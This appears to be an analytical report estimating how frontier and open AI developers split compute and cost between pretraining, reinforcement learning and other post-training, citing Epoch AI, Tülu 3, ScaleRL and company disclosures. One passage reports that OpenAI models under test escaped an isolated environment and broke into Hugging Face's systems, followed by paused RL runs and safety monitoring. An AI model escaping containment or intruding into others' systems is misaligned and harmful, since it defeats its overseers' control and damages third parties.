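A week after the launch, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio and the previous one are consistent if both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, which would put Grok 3's reinforcement learning at about 10 percent of its pretraining compute, well above DeepSeek-R1's share in the same year. R&D World reported that Tony Wu, a research scientist at xAI, described the change without a number, saying that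 the company was putting "a lot of compute into reasoning and RL".

xAI's own wording leaves room for a lower share. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, the company used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to refine the model's reasoning "at pretraining scale". A job that fills as many processors as pretraining but runs for half as long would fit that description too. At this size, small differences in running time are large amounts of compute. The 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, R1 and their data would occupy 200,000 processors for 44 minutes, ignoring the difference between chips.

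Grok 4's share also depends on whether xAI compared FLOP or GPU time. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. If the two stages of Grok 4 took equal GPU time, the midpoints of these ranges imply that reinforcement learning used 50 percent as many FLOP as pretraining. The extremes imply a range of 14 to 133 percent.

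Even the lowest of these estimates implies a large amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining matched that, 14 percent of it would be 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If xAI spent half of that on reinforcement learning, it paid nearly 100 times as much as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

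### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In an article dated 26 September 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model released in February 2025. GPT-5 came out that August and did better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding.

Until recently, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made additional post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and a developer could cut pretraining compute to about a tenth and still get the same performance.

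Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | 1% |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | 10% |

The share rises tenfold in this example because the base model is smaller, while post-training compute stays the same. For InstructGPT and Tülu 3, longer pretraining lowered the share. A rising share at a closed laboratory could therefore mean more post-training, less pretraining or both.

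Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI stopped short of GPT-4.5's total compute is that it lacked the time. The saving alone doesn't explain the lower total, because OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning until the compute was equal. But scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and use more compute on a large model, and good training tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and then released the result.

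The explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies with the benchmark. The $200 million figure is also illustrative. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. However, its list of large models puts GPT-4.5's total compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of Grok 3's. Epoch AI marks that estimate as low-precision. Its method for estimating compute from benchmark scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known.

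A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, because a developer can pretrain it on far more text than its size calls for so that it takes less compute to run. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining alone, nearly all of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

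Even if Epoch AI is right about the totals and GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, GPT-5's training could have been mostly pretraining or mostly reinforcement learning. Assume that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that GPT-5 took just under that, and that GPT-5's base model needed as much compute as GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the top of that range, post-training could have used at most 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 28 percent of pretraining compute. At the bottom, it could have used up to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 540 percent.

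Epoch AI also expected the trend to end soon. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. From 1 percent of pretraining compute in September 2024, that pace would raise the share to 10 percent in January 2025 and 100 percent in May, if pretraining compute stayed constant. Grok 4's chart appeared two months later. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2 percent to total compute when the share is 1 percent, but doubles the total when the share is 100 percent. Beyond that point, the number of available processors limits further growth.

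### Several models on one base

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, claimed in 2025 that several of OpenAI's models shared one base model. If so, OpenAI made much of its progress in that period through post-training alone.

Other evidence is compatible with the claim but doesn't confirm it. In its list of large models, Epoch AI writes that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. That could be GPT-4o or a newer model. Epoch AI doesn't estimate compute for o1 or o3, because a reasoning model's benchmark scores also depend on how long it reasons before answering.

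Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) notes that each earlier generation of GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and GPT-5 broke the pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. These releases make a shift toward post-training likely but don't show how large it was, since a new base model of moderate size and an old one with more reinforcement learning may look much the same to a customer.

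The share for any single release would also be misleading if several releases used the same base model. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model, then builds three assistants directly from it with 10, 30 and 50 units of post-training. Each assistant has a share of 50 percent or less, but the company has used 90 units on post-training in total. If each assistant instead starts from the previous one's weights, the third has a share of 90 percent, because its weights result from all three rounds of post-training.

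The claim shouldn't be extended to OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an EU AI Act disclosure dated 2 September, states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Reuse may return in later versions, since the summary also covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle and OpenAI has described reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra.

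### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Those runs became public because OpenAI stopped them. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run" while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

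Reinforcement learning at OpenAI is therefore a major project with its own schedule and security requirements, and holding it back delays future models. But "largest" compares this run only with other reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI doesn't give the run's FLOP, GPU-hours or length, or compare it with Astra's pretraining, so the description would fit a run that used 10 percent of pretraining compute or 200 percent.

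The only compute figure in the August post is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models' activity for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the generation it monitors. OpenAI requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If generating rollouts takes up the same share of compute as it did at Xiaomi, monitoring would add about 9 percent to the compute used in a reinforcement learning run. This added compute grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, but it is used to supervise the model rather than train it.

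Axios reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If the run used more compute than GPT-4.5's, as "largest" implies, Epoch AI was right to forecast that GPT-6 would reverse the decline in training compute. At full use, 100,000 GPUs provide 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, close to the 2.788 million used for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. OpenAI didn't specify how long the run lasted or how it divided the time between training stages.

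On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", again without giving proportions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the architecture. He said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" but gave no amount. His remark could cover training, testing, monitoring or all three.

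A search found no outside estimates of how Astra's compute is split between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes no model released in 2026. Cursor's percentage is the only number available for the newest closed models, and it comes from a specialist coding model built on another developer's base model.

### Why these totals don't reveal the safety budget

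A developer that reports equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning discloses almost nothing about compute for the rest of post-training. If a model used 100 units for pretraining, 100 for reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, and 2 for SFT, preference training and safety combined, cutting those 2 units to 0.5 or raising them to 10 would still leave post-training roughly equal to pretraining. InstructGPT's entire post-training, relative to its pretraining, would also be too small to affect that comparison.

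The descriptions published with the totals are mostly about capability. Cursor's post on Composer 1.5 discusses coding ability, speed and long tasks, and doesn't mention safety. For Composer 2.5, the company says it also worked on communication style and on how much effort the model puts into a task. Preference optimization used to handle qualities like these, but they are now counted in the same 85 percent as everything else.

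Even OpenAI might find it hard to separate the compute used for safety from the rest. It attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning", and it is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour across many kinds of tasks. A single coding rollout can then earn reward for working code and lose it for ignoring a security restriction. OpenAI could count all of that rollout's compute as safety, none of it, or only the extra compute for grading.

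Test results also don't show how much compute went into post-training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques, which can raise a refusal rate without using more compute.

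## Whether more fine-tuning compute improves a model

SFT and preference optimization take so little compute that developers could easily do more of both. Doubling the SFT data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would have raised its total post-training compute by only about a fifth. Tests from that project suggest that useful new data was scarcer than compute.

### New data and repeated data

Lambert and colleagues trained models on smaller samples of their SFT data with the same mix of sources. The average score rose with sample size up to the full dataset, with large gains on GSM8K. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. The team didn't go beyond the full dataset because they had set other prompts aside for preference optimization, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would have ended.

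Repeating the same examples helped much less. The team trained Llama 3.0 on the older Tülu 2 data for different numbers of passes and found no improvement beyond two. A third pass takes as much compute as training on an equal amount of new data, so the extra compute alone did not improve the model. This limit isn't universal, since InstructGPT's SFT baseline benefited from many more passes over a much smaller dataset.

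The choice of base model mattered more than the amount of SFT data. After training on the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on the MATH benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, scored 56.4. That 25-point range is about three times Llama's gain from all the mathematics examples in the SFT data.

For DPO, scores on several benchmarks improved as the number of different prompts grew. The team also expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding to its 64,000 prompts. Four answers to a prompt make six possible pairs, so the larger set used almost every possible comparison. The average score didn't improve, and scores on GSM8K, DROP and AlpacaEval fell slightly.

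Even new prompts didn't always help. Lambert and colleagues used only 271,409 of their 354,192 available preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. They left out the rest, which were based on real chat logs, because the average score was higher without them, though they did use them for the 70-billion-parameter model. Preference pairs written for mathematics and coding improved neither skill.

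More passes over preference data can make a model worse. In one comparison, the starting SFT model scored 55.7. One pass of length-adjusted DPO raised the score to 57.3, but three passes with the same data and settings, and three times the compute, lowered it to 53.4. A lower learning rate brought the three-pass score up to 56.1, still below the single-pass score. Zephyr did benefit from three passes, but on chat benchmarks rather than a broad average.

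### Over-optimization

In RLHF, training against a reward model also makes answers worse past a certain point, even as the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. In reinforcement learning, the gold model's score changed roughly as follows:

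gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the smaller reward model becomes misleading. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2. Training past d = 12.2 leaves the model worse than when it started.

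Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. A developer who wants to spend more compute on RLHF therefore needs a better reward model first, which usually means collecting more judgements. The exact curve may differ with human judges, since the experiment measured disagreement between two models. DeepSeek limited R1's preference rewards to the end of training to avoid over-optimizing against the reward model.

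Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers avoids the reward model's flaws, but training can still damage abilities that the program doesn't check. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K with different penalties for moving away from the starting model. With weaker penalties, the model drifted further and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. In one set of runs, however, the model that drifted furthest had the highest average.

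Newer experiments show more mixed side effects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics scores rose, while its scores in other subjects rose on some tests and fell on others. When they trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same data, many of those scores moved in the opposite direction.

They also measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose, but its coverage fell below the base model's. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and coverage from 34 to 51 percent.

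A likely reason is that reinforcement learning concentrates the model's answers on fewer strategies. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model does better when the favoured strategy works but worse on problems that need a strategy training has suppressed. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used it.

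### Longer returns from checkable answers

RLVR can use far more compute than SFT or DPO before performance on the trained tasks stops improving. The model writes new answers each time it returns to a problem, so repeated problems still provide new training data.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied these returns in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors. They developed a recipe called ScaleRL and described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

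R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R_0 is the starting value. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for ScaleRL in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The table shows what this value of B implies and includes a slower recipe for comparison.

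| Compute | Share of possible gain, B = 2 | Share of possible gain, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 67% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 80% |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 89% |

The curve predicted long runs well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, they fitted it to 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000. The longest run took about 190 times as many GPU-hours as RLVR for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and it used GB200s, which are faster than the H100s used for Tülu 3.

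These runs also went through their data many times. At the study's standard batch size of 48 prompts, 7,400 training steps would cover the roughly 52,000 problems almost seven times, and the longest run used larger batches. SFT on the Tülu 2 data had stopped improving after two passes.

The returns still have a ceiling, which depends on the recipe. In the comparison with other published methods, ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61 percent correct, give or take 2 points. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer with little compute could easily choose the wrong one.

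A better base model can also replace a lot of reinforcement learning. Scout surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, though this comparison excludes the much larger compute needed to pretrain Scout.

The forecasts apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues tested them on 1,000 problems held out of the training set, so the curve mainly predicts success on similar problems. In runs with small batches, scores on those problems kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had levelled off.

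Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta has reported gains that follow the simpler rule for its 2026 model Muse Spark, whose scores on its training tasks rose with the number of steps.

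The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the one also trained on 5,000 coding problems began to level off. Each kind of training was run only once, so the difference may not be due to the coding problems. Forecasts for coding and planning were also less reliable than those for mathematics. A developer therefore can't tell from a short run how much additional reinforcement learning will be worthwhile.

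### Two answers to the best split

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how much pretraining to give up for more reinforcement learning. Two studies reach different conclusions about how the best split changes as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with small chess models. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) derives the best split mathematically for a much simpler system.

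| | Shen and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Transformers with 20 to 680 million parameters | Single-layer networks, described by equations and checked in simulations |
| Stages that vary | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Best reinforcement learning share as the budget grows | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Important assumption in the forecast | Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same gain | Fine-tuning leaves the features learned in pretraining unchanged |

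Shen and colleagues pretrained their models on records of human chess games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. Chess required little enough compute that the team could train from many pretraining checkpoints and compare the results at equal total compute.

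For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent of total training compute as the budget grew. This is about 5 to 47 percent of pretraining compute, leaving out the small SFT stage. A curve fitted to all the runs put the best share at about 20 percent of total compute at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, and 28 percent at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

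The same curve explains why pretraining should come first:

score after reinforcement learning = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(C_RL / C_ref)

The first term gives the score at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref, and is higher for models that predict human games better. The second term gives the gain from changing reinforcement learning compute, C_RL. The slope g was larger for models pretrained on more tokens, so weak pretraining lowered both the score and the rate of improvement. Once a model was good enough, extra pretraining helped less and reinforcement learning became the better use of compute.

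This result holds for a single attempt at each puzzle. When the models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning added little except for the smallest, and more pretraining was often the better choice. The straight-line rule also has no upper limit, so it could overstate the value of reinforcement learning at budgets beyond those tested.

The shares would probably be much higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 H200 GPU-hours. Pretraining with the study's largest budget, 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, would take only about 46 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilization, although training such small models rarely reaches that level.

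In Patel and colleagues' system, pretraining finds useful features in unlabelled data, and fine-tuning trains a simple classifier on those features to make a series of decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, using labels that are sometimes wrong. Reinforcement learning gives accurate feedback but rewards the classifier only when every decision in the series is correct.

With six decisions, a classifier that is right half the time earns a reward in only 1.6 percent of attempts. At 80 percent accuracy, that rises to 26 percent. A little SFT therefore makes reinforcement learning much more productive. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model showed a similar effect on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning without SFT made almost no progress at first.

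The best split of compute gave pretraining the largest share at every plotted budget. More errors in the SFT labels shifted the best split toward reinforcement learning. With a fifth of the labels wrong, reinforcement learning's share first rose with the budget and then fell. Longer SFT gave reinforcement learning a faster start and raised its final accuracy, so extra compute for SFT could be useful.

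The two results don't necessarily conflict. Shen and colleagues kept the SFT recipe fixed, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues let SFT grow too, and assumed an unlimited supply of labelled examples without counting what it takes to obtain them. That makes SFT look more scalable than it was for Tülu 3. They also count the same compute for an SFT example as for a reinforcement learning attempt, but a reasoning model may use 27 times as much compute on a problem with 16 attempts as on one SFT answer.

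Frontier developers can't take a percentage directly from either study. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments, and Patel and colleagues' single-layer networks resemble language models even less than the chess models do. Shen and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and found that better pretraining again led to higher scores and faster gains, but they didn't search for the best compute split there. Both studies support the finding that reinforcement learning works better from a well-pretrained model, which is the result most likely to carry over to frontier models. It is still unknown whether the best share of compute for reinforcement learning keeps rising at that scale.

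Both studies also assume that training happens in separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, instead mixed mid-training data into the last part of pretraining and kept using it during reinforcement learning. A 124-million-parameter model trained this way solved reasoning puzzles more accurately than one trained in separate stages with the same total compute. If larger models benefit too, developers may have good reason to mix the stages, which would blur the boundary used to calculate the post-training share.

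## Costs outside the final training run

A figure for the final training run covers only the processors that produced the released weights. The developer also pays people to write and rank answers, pays for answers and judgements generated by stronger models, and runs trials whose weights nobody uses. For a small model, these costs can be many times the cost of the final run.

### Human demonstrations and rankings

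InstructGPT's labelers probably cost about as much as its final training runs, or more. They produced 45,932 demonstrations and rankings, and the two reported runs took 64.9 petaflop/s-days. At the utilization measured for Olmo 3, H100s would need about 4,200 GPU-hours to do the same computation. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $8,300, or 18 cents per demonstration or ranking. OpenAI's processors in 2022 did less work per dollar, but even at ten times the price, the compute would cost less than $2 per item, while carefully ranking up to nine answers takes minutes of a labeler's time.

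Expert work is far more expensive. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each problem or example that an expert prepares. They apply this price to two models trained with reinforcement learning:

- The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute to train MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, using 140,000 problems. At $100 each, the problems would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute.
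- SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples. The examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

The $100 figure is a guess, and MiniMax didn't publish what it paid for data. The price at which data would cost as much as compute is more reliable. It is $3.57 per problem for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 per example for SkyRL-SQL.

### A worked example: the Tülu 3 preference data

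Many developers now buy judgements from a stronger model instead. For most of Tülu 3's preference data, Lambert and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 22 for each prompt and had each model write an answer. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects and gave a short reason for each rating. Under the team's template, each request covers all four answers but only one aspect. The team picked the preferred and rejected answers much as Zephyr's developers had.

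This procedure produced 251,519 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the other 19,890, the team had GPT-4o remove a constraint from a prompt, then used an answer to the changed prompt as the rejected answer.

The cost depends on the lengths of the texts, which have to be assumed. This estimate uses 100 tokens for a prompt, 400 for each answer, 500 for the rating instructions, and 300 for GPT-4o's four ratings and reasons together. Each request contains the prompt, four answers and the instructions, which total 2,200 tokens. Four requests per prompt make 8,800 tokens read and 1,200 written. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) lists the GPT-4o version that the team used at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the four requests cost 3.4 cents.

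| Step | Main token count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 21 open models | 384 million written | $205 |
| Answers from GPT-4o | 18 million written | $194 |
| Judging, text read | 2.2 billion | $5,530 |
| Judging, ratings and reasons | 302 million written | $3,020 |
| Pairs with a removed constraint | 10 million written | $120 |
| Total | | about $9,100 |
| DPO run, 80 GPU-hours at $2 | | $160 |

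The open models in the pool average about 19 billion parameters. Running them cost $205, assuming the team used its own H100s at 5 percent utilization.

By this estimate, the data cost 57 times as much as the DPO run. The team sent its requests in batches, and a 50% batch discount would lower the ratio to 29. If the answers were twice as long, the data would cost about 50% more.

Whether preference data costs more than training depends on the size of the model, because a preference pair costs the same whatever model trains on it, while the cost of training grows with the number of parameters. The 334,302 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $11,900 to make, compared with $2,400 for the DPO run. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the DPO run cost roughly $14,000, slightly more than it would cost to make the same number of pairs.

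The team could also have used another judge with little loss in performance. In a test on 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's judgements averaged 57.3, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B and 56.9 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's size, so we estimate the compute for judging using the Llama model instead. Reading and writing 2.5 billion tokens with its 405 billion parameters takes 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute used in all three stages of training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and about 0.3 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Including judging would therefore make this model's post-training share several times higher.

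Larger developers generate far more synthetic data. Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* reports that big companies spend over $10 million on running models to create datasets, while open projects spend about $10 on an instruction dataset. The $10 million figure covers synthetic text on the scale of pretraining, so only part of it would belong to post-training. Tülu 3's estimated $9,100 is well above the $10 for open projects and about a thousandth of what the big companies spend.

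### Discarded runs, evaluation and staff

The Tülu 3 report gives enough detail to estimate the compute spent on some discarded runs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the SFT runs with the two seeds that the team rejected took about 6,400 GPU-hours, compared with 7,296 for the entire final recipe. The seed it chose scored 0.8 points higher than the default.

At 8 billion parameters, training four discarded SFT seeds took about 770 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 864 in the final recipe. The team also lists 14 of the preference mixtures it tried. If each trial had taken as long as the final DPO run, the 14 trials would have added 1,120 GPU-hours, though many of the mixtures were smaller.

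Some discarded runs were well worth the compute. On the final preference mixture for the 70-billion-parameter model, lowering the learning rate raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4. The DPO stage added only 3.6 points in the released model, so without the second run the team might have concluded that DPO barely helped. Trial models also have to be evaluated. Evaluation and merging together took about a quarter of Olmo 3's SFT stage.

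Salaries can exceed the compute bill of a small project. The final runs for all three sizes of Tülu 3 cost about $91,000. That would pay for less than six months of one engineer's work at $200,000 a year, and more than a dozen people worked on the project. At a frontier company, compute costs more than salaries. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025. The remaining $5.3 billion covered staff, marketing, purchased data and everything else.

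### Borrowed compute

A model trained on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute that trained the stronger model, but its own GPU-hours don't include that compute. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o for its ratings and many of its SFT answers, Zephyr used outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek-V3 used outputs from an R1-series model.

There is a good case for leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher's developer has already spent it and would have done so without the student. Thousands of projects may learn from the same teacher, and adding the full amount to each project's total would count the same training run thousands of times. A paying customer also covers part of the teacher's training cost through the price per token. Someone who wants to repeat the recipe can buy the same kind of outputs, so they will pay only for the student's own compute and the API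 bill.

One argument for counting the teacher model's compute is that the student's low post-training share depends on the teacher. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't reach a new level of ability with as little post-training compute as the student used. Readers who treat the student's share as typical of alignment or reasoning training will underestimate how much compute the first developer needed. The student may also pick up the teacher's faults, and readers can't trace them if the teacher isn't named.

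The post-training share depends heavily on how a teacher model's training compute is assigned to the student. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Assigning all of it to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would give a post-training share of 1,400 to 7,000 percent. Another method is to divide it among GPT-4o's users in proportion to the tokens the model generates for them. If GPT-4o generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the part assigned to Tülu 3's preference data would be 0.005 to 0.02 percent of the student's pretraining compute.

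The first method makes no sense for any single student, and the second requires a number that only OpenAI knows. The student's share is more useful if it excludes the teacher's compute, provided that the developer names the teachers and states how much data came from them. An estimate of the compute originally needed to create a capability must include the teacher's training.

Developers can train on large amounts of another model's output without reporting it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, its competitor, of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models, about 14 times the number of examples in Tülu 3's SFT data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention the alleged extraction as one possible reason why a company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments of its own.

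### Research compute at three companies

In a study published by Epoch AI in March 2026, Denain and Wu examined how much of a company's research and development compute goes into final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong that January. The researchers compared each company's spending over a year with the estimated cost of the models it released in a year-long window starting one quarter later. They used the later window because developers pay for most of the compute months before a release. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

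To get the cost of the final runs, they converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The estimate assumes a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT, a lower one for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. It repeats the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. The method is reasonably accurate for DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining hours are known. With 25 percent utilization and the assumed peak speed for 8-bit training, it gives 2.4 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.664 million that DeepSeek reports.

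| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

It is more certain that final runs account for a minority of costs than that the individual percentages are right. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. The researchers estimate that Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million, and leaving out the whole family lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research on video. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees to outside providers but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

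Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research amount spread over several years. Epoch AI calls these numbers quite uncertain and the categories unclear. The treatment of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. The study's main text gives a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The lower range would make each FLOP about three times as expensive.

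All the percentages measure spending. Experiments use processors less fully than a long final run does, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of total FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

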